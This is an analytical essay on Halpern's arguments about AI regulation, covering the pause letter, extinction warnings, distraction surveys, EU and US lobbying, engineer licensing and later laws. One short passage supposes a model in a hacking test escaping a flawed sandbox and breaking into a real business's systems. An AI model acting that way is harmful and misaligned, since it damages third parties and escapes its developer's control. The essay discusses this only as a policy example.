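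The letter's best-known passage is a series of questions about whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace them, and risk losing control of civilization. Halpern calls the fears in the letter "not theoretical" and illustrates them with phishing, malware and job losses. These are good examples for the questions about propaganda and jobs, but not for the other two, because a criminal who uses a chatbot to write malware is in control of it, and so is an employer who uses one to replace staff. Two years after calling superintelligence science fiction, Halpern appears to endorse the whole letter but argues only for the parts that fit her earlier work.

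Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" that Halpern borrows in the same article, did not endorse the letter. It cited their paper, and they replied within days. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, they wrote that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

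"Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She also found it unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4, and plans for licensing later ran into the same problem. The article noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. Halpern's examples are close to these researchers' concerns, and she could have used their argument to separate the letter's worries about the present from its speculative ones.

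Altman opposed the pause for a different reason. He told the Senate that audits and safety tests mattered more than a pause set by the calendar, though he expected OpenAI would sometimes need to stop when it found something it didn't understand. Even Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he took it "spiritually, not literally". He was mainly concerned about companies releasing untested systems to huge numbers of people.

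In the same article, Halpern treats President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October, as a wish list. That description fits much of the order, in which Biden asked agencies for studies and guidelines and called on Congress to pass a privacy law that he could not enact himself. But he also used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. That requirement was binding until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Halpern was right to think the order a poor substitute for legislation, because Trump could revoke it without Congress.

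### Whether warnings about the future distract people

Halpern complained in 2023 that talk about the future of AI ignored "the present danger". Her best example is the extinction statement of 30 May 2023, a single sentence that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed it, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They didn't mention any harm AI was already doing or ask for a particular law.

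The complaint doesn't fit the Senate hearing. Near the end, Altman said the participants had spent most of their time on current risks, and Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks". The dangers Hawley listed were lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that this was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what was.

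A broader version of the complaint is that warnings of extinction make people care less about everything else. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how serious those outcomes would be. The third study used all three measures.

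Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this increase was weaker in the third study. The best support for the distraction argument came from the second study, where participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third study. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than a catastrophe.

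This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that worrying about extinction uses it up. But a survey respondent can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, while a legislature has limited time and a foundation can't spend the same money on two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the survey result as evidence about individuals and leaves open what it means for funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Halpern's complaint was mainly about the public debate and what companies and politicians did with it, so the experiments test only part of her complaint.

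People who believe in institutional distraction still have to explain how it works. One suggestion is that talk of extinction creates hype, which attracts investment and draws attention away from present harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler account, in which ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the fear of extinction. More hype would not necessarily reduce scrutiny of current products, and could well increase it.

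Even so, if the risk of extinction is real, it would be a mistake to ignore it until present harms are under control. A 2023 *Nature* editorial came close to recommending that when it urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The principle is right, but it isn't enough to decide how a government should divide its budget.

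People who want action on catastrophic risk may also have reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, and they found that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. This favours the examples Halpern chose in December 2023 as a way to persuade people, though it doesn't show which danger is greater.

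The line between present and future harm is also less clear than this dispute suggests. For example, a company might test a model's hacking skills in what the company believes is a sealed simulation, but a setup mistake could let the model break into a real business's computers.

The break-in would be a present harm to the business. It would also be a small example of what safety researchers warn about, because the model would have done something its developer did not intend, though this would fall far short of a permanent loss of human control. After such a case, it would be hard to maintain Altman's 2023 distinction between existing models, which needed no licence, and dangerous future ones, or to assume that a law against present harms can leave loss of control for later.

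## 2024 to 2026: Corporate power and the search for a regulator

Halpern's fullest argument about who should control AI is "The Coming Tech Autocracy", a review of four books in The New York Review of Books of 7 November 2024. She wrote it before Donald Trump's election victory that week. *AI Needs You* is by Verity Harding, a former head of public policy at Google DeepMind, and *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) is by Gary Marcus, who testified beside Sam Altman in 2023. The MIT computer scientist Daniela Rus and Gregory Mone are mostly optimistic about AI in *The Mind's Mirror*. The journalist Madhumita Murgia reports on people it has harmed in *Code Dependent*.

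The essay opens with several technology investors who had shunned Trump in 2016 and 2020 but were now supporting him. Halpern attributes the change to the Republican platform, which promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and end a "crackdown" on cryptocurrency. Two of these investors, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, ran a firm with AI funds worth billions. Halpern writes that "public concern is no match for corporate dollars", and cites two Ipsos polls as evidence of that concern. In a November 2023 poll, more than 70 percent of Americans, Democrats and Republicans alike, favoured standards to test AI and ensure its safety. An earlier poll found that 83 percent did not trust AI companies to develop the technology responsibly.

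This is a democratic argument for regulation: most people want rules, so a government that refuses to write them must be serving somebody else. The polls are better evidence of what people want than of whom the government serves. It is easy to tell a pollster that companies should test AI, and someone who believes it may still vote on prices or immigration. A company whose profits depend on one clause of a bill will lobby over that clause for years. Legislators can therefore disappoint a majority without anyone bribing them, and that problem is harder to fix than corruption.

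Halpern never mentions extinction in the essay. The publisher's description of Marcus's book lists "even our extinction" as a possible outcome, and the book calls the alignment problem unsolved, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *AI in the Crosshairs*. Halpern takes up Marcus's demands but leaves out these reasons for them. Public opinion does not justify the omission, since 61 percent of Americans said in a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll that AI could threaten civilization. Halpern fears instead that a few companies will gain so much money and power that they can decide "what's best for the rest of us".

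She also discusses the race with China. Trump had told Andreessen and Horowitz that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win. Halpern, following Harding, calls the race a convenient pretext for letting companies do as they like. It can be a pretext, but it also led the Biden administration to restrict advanced chip exports in 2022, at the expense of American manufacturers. A government worried about China may have more reason to regulate its own companies.

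### Her replies to the industry

Halpern quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, to represent the view that regulation stifles innovation. He warned that "overeager Washington policymakers" might slow a technology that could help with climate change and future pandemics. She calls this an "age-old canard" but gives no evidence that it is false. Rules have drawbacks, and a better answer would have weighed them against the harm the rules prevent.

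She does better against Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, who said in 2023 that governments should wait for "some meaningful harm" before regulating AI. Halpern answers that the harm has already happened. In 2023, 98 percent of the deepfakes found online were pornographic, and almost all of those showed women. She also cites Murgia's accounts of a Dutch police algorithm that identifies children who may one day commit a crime, and an American drone system in Yemen that chose whom to kill from patterns of behaviour, without confirming their identities. She can't add the safety researchers' reply that some harms can't be undone, because she has left such harms out.

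Andreessen's position had been subtler. He would accept regulation of applications but not of the underlying technology, because that would be "regulating math". Halpern calls this bizarre and doesn't discuss it further, although regulating applications could address most of her own examples. A law about policing could stop the Dutch system without regulating how developers train their models. The weakness of Andreessen's position is that the whole burden of regulation would fall on the police force or hospital that buys a model, and not on the developer, who knows the most about its faults. If a thousand products use one faulty model, fixing the model is also cheaper than fixing each product.

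### What the 100 million euros paid for

Halpern writes that lobbyists for OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and other companies almost derailed the European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law at the time. She says they spent more than 100 million euros in a single year trying to make its rules voluntary. The figure closely matches one in *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence. The group put the technology industry's annual spending on lobbying in Brussels at 113 million euros, across 651 companies and trade associations. The ten largest spenders accounted for 40 million. The total covers lobbying on all of the EU's digital policies, including new laws on competition and online content. The group did not work out how much was spent on the AI Act, so Halpern's sentence overstates the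 sum by an unknown but probably large amount.

The record of meetings is better evidence that the lobbying took place. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society groups. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said Microsoft's ethics staff had urged her to support voluntary commitments. Most of the written requests were narrower. Microsoft wanted to delete references to the independent experts who would check the largest models. Google and Microsoft opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material. They also wanted to exempt chatbots' text from the duty to tell people they were dealing with AI.

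Halpern says Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe when this lobbying failed, but he made the threat in May 2023, before Parliament had voted on its position and months before Google and Microsoft sent some of these requests. He said OpenAI would try to comply and would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. He soon took the threat back, but it was still a strange thing to say a few days after asking the US Senate for regulation.

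Her account leaves out the Europeans who agreed with him. The French government, which hoped that the start-up Mistral would become a European rival to OpenAI, thought the proposed duties too strict. Executives of 150 European companies signed a letter warning of disproportionate costs. These opponents had commercial interests too, but their opposition makes it harder to describe the fight as American companies against European voters.

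Since then the spending has grown to an estimated 151 million euros a year, again for the whole industry, according to Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*. The evidence for Halpern's point about voluntary rules is also better now. In March 2025, European lawmakers complained that a draft code of practice for the AI Act presented some mandatory duties as "entirely voluntary", Fortune (2025) reported. These duties included testing whether models could spread disinformation or cause discrimination on a large scale.

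### Who paid the fellows in Congress

Halpern accuses technology companies of a "multipronged effort of regulatory capture". Her evidence is a single sentence from Politico about an organization "backed by Silicon Valley billionaires" that was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. She does not name the organization, but Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* identifies it as Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy funded the fellows through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

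Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of the AI safety community, had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. Critics in Politico's article feared that its fellows would draw Congress's attention to the risk of extinction and away from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". Halpern used the Politico article to show companies placing their own people in government, though she could have used it to support the separate argument that extinction risk is a distraction.

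Open Philanthropy had ties to the AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's officers sat on Anthropic's board. A fellow in Senator Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI. Several experts with Open Philanthropy funding supported model licensing, but Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that it would entrench the leading companies.

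The foundation's spokesman, Mike Levine, called it "misguided" to think money was the motive, and said licensing would burden the richest developers and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. Levine also said the foundation had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, and Horizon's director said it did not select for belief in long-term risks. But Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowships in its own name. According to a 2022 document that Politico found, the programme would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophes, though it also valued "ideological diversity".

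Outsiders were right to ask who paid people who help write laws. The evidence shows a foundation promoting its own view of AI, with financial connections it should have made easier to see. It doesn't show companies capturing a regulator, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing. Halpern's accusation better fits another programme, in which the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed six AI fellows in Congress with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

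By 2026 industry-funded critics were targeting the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the head of Build American AI attacking an "ecosystem pushing AI doomerism", and cites a report that puts Moskovitz's foundation at the centre of that ecosystem. Build American AI is the advocacy arm of a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz, the firm Halpern criticizes at the start of her essay.

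### The remedies she compares

Marcus and Rus both want a federal agency for AI, similar to the one that approves drugs. Halpern thinks this is a good idea but doubts that any president could create an effective one. A Republican would not try, she says, and a Democrat would face the Supreme Court, which in June 2024 had ended *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The decision weakens agencies whose powers are vague. But Congress can still grant specific powers, such as ordering a test or withdrawing a product, so the ruling is mainly a reason to draft the law carefully.

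Harding suggests an international body modelled on ICANN, the non-governmental organization that coordinates internet addresses. Halpern admits that the body could not enforce its rules and that private companies own the AI systems. Companies follow ICANN because an address that the rest of the internet doesn't recognize is useless, but an AI developer's products would still work if it ignored a similar body. Marcus prefers something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but says governments must first regulate AI at home.

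Marcus also demands transparency about how systems work, payment and consent when companies train on people's data, and much wider liability. He would abolish Section 230, which shields internet platforms from lawsuits over what their users post and may also protect AI companies. *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes his complaint that companies expect the public to absorb the damage "without them paying a nickel". One advantage of liability is that courts already exist to enforce it, but Congress would have to change Section 230 first.

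Halpern calls the Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma's proposal to license engineers "by far the most intriguing." Sharma (2025) argues that harmful AI comes from bad engineering decisions, which engineers make because they lack skill or because employers want products quickly. She opens with the pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of medical AI tools within months. One review she cites examined 62 models for diagnosing Covid-19 or predicting its course and found none fit for clinical use.

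Under her scheme, universities would offer accredited degrees with compulsory courses in safety, security and ethics. Engineers would then need a licence to build commercial AI products, although academic researchers and open-source volunteers would not. A licensing board would decide which jobs count, for instance whether compiling training data is AI engineering. Professional bodies would write detailed technical and ethical standards and keep them current. Anyone who broke the standards could face a fine, suspension or loss of the licence. People harmed by a product could also sue its engineers for malpractice, and courts would judge those engineers by the accepted practice of their profession, as they do with doctors.

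The scheme is meant to give employees grounds to refuse an order. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean negligent care. If the profession decided that releasing very capable models for anyone to download was against the public interest, Meta could not make its engineers do it. Sharma also wants to stop people on large teams from shifting blame to one another, and she cites the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The American Society of Civil Engineers held the engineer who sealed the final design responsible for all of it. She wants the same rule for whoever approves an AI product, and it would work even if software had written most of the code.

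Halpern says the engineer licensing scheme "bypasses the tech companies", needs no new government bureaucracy and is nimble. The claim about bureaucracy is wrong. Doctors are licensed by state medical boards, which state legislatures create. Governors appoint most of the members, and most boards employ lawyers, investigators and licensing specialists, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States*. Sharma wants Congress to set up a well-funded federal board for AI, and suggests that a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce the standards. Sharma's final text came out after Halpern's essay, and the draft Halpern read may have been less explicit. But a compulsory licence always requires somebody with legal power to refuse it. Engineer licensing therefore needs an act of Congress, the same obstacle that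 made Halpern give up on a federal agency.

It may not be nimble either, since Sharma's model for a good professional standard, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, took thousands of experts six years to produce. In *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier was not sure the idea was feasible yet. One of his readers pointed out that doctors and lawyers work among the public, who can see their mistakes, while AI engineers often work in secret. A witness mentioned the proposal at a Senate hearing in September 2024, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

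Engineer licensing would help most with careless work, such as the Covid tools. It would help less when a powerful model behaves dangerously even though its developers followed every accepted practice, because nobody yet knows which practices make such a model safe. In that case someone has to examine the model itself, which is the purpose of model licensing.

### What governments did next

Halpern appears to have published nothing on AI since this essay. She has written about other subjects, including Trump and elections in a 2025 New Yorker article that is on the reading list of the magazine's *The “Cognitive Élite” Seize Washington*. Her last published forecast about AI is that a Republican administration and its technology donors would probably attack any of these remedies, leaving companies to set the terms of AI by default.

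Events in Washington largely proved her right. Trump revoked Biden's order and, in December 2025, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reported that by March 2026 his plan for AI included overriding such laws, along with some measures on child safety and electricity prices. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reported that the largest technology and AI companies spent more than $100 million on lobbying in 2025, and that Meta spent more than any other company in any industry.

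But Congress did not always go along. In July 2025 the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Two months earlier, Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Halpern had complained in her essay that most victims had no legal recourse.

The bigger gap in her forecast is that it leaves out the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest developers,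 starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). Halpern had ended a 2018 essay on privacy with hope in state laws, but six years later she wrote as if only Congress, which was paralysed, could regulate AI in the United States.

These laws are modest. Developers write the frameworks themselves, which makes much of this self-governance, though the law requires them to publish the frameworks. New York's law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of such a company's revenue. The laws are the best evidence against Halpern's pessimism, but they mainly address catastrophic risks, which she left out. California's covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause a billion dollars of damage, and it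 does not help a job applicant rejected by biased software.

She also did not foresee that Trump's own administration would investigate the companies. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. According to CBS News, in "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents", the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month Axios reported, in "The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe", that Anthropic expected possible changes to its models' design. The investigation relies on the FTC's long-standing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it required no new agency or law. But an investigation may not lead to a penalty, and an agency that can choose its targets under a vague standard can also use that power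 to punish companies the president dislikes.

Europe, whose law Halpern admired, has moved closer to her forecast. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". These duties cover software for uses such as hiring and policing, so the delay affects the harms she has written about most. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) compared the original proposal with the industry's requests, article by article, and concluded that large technology companies had shaped it. The resemblance suggests industry influence, but the Commission had its own reason for a delay, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans apps that create fake nude images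 of real people.
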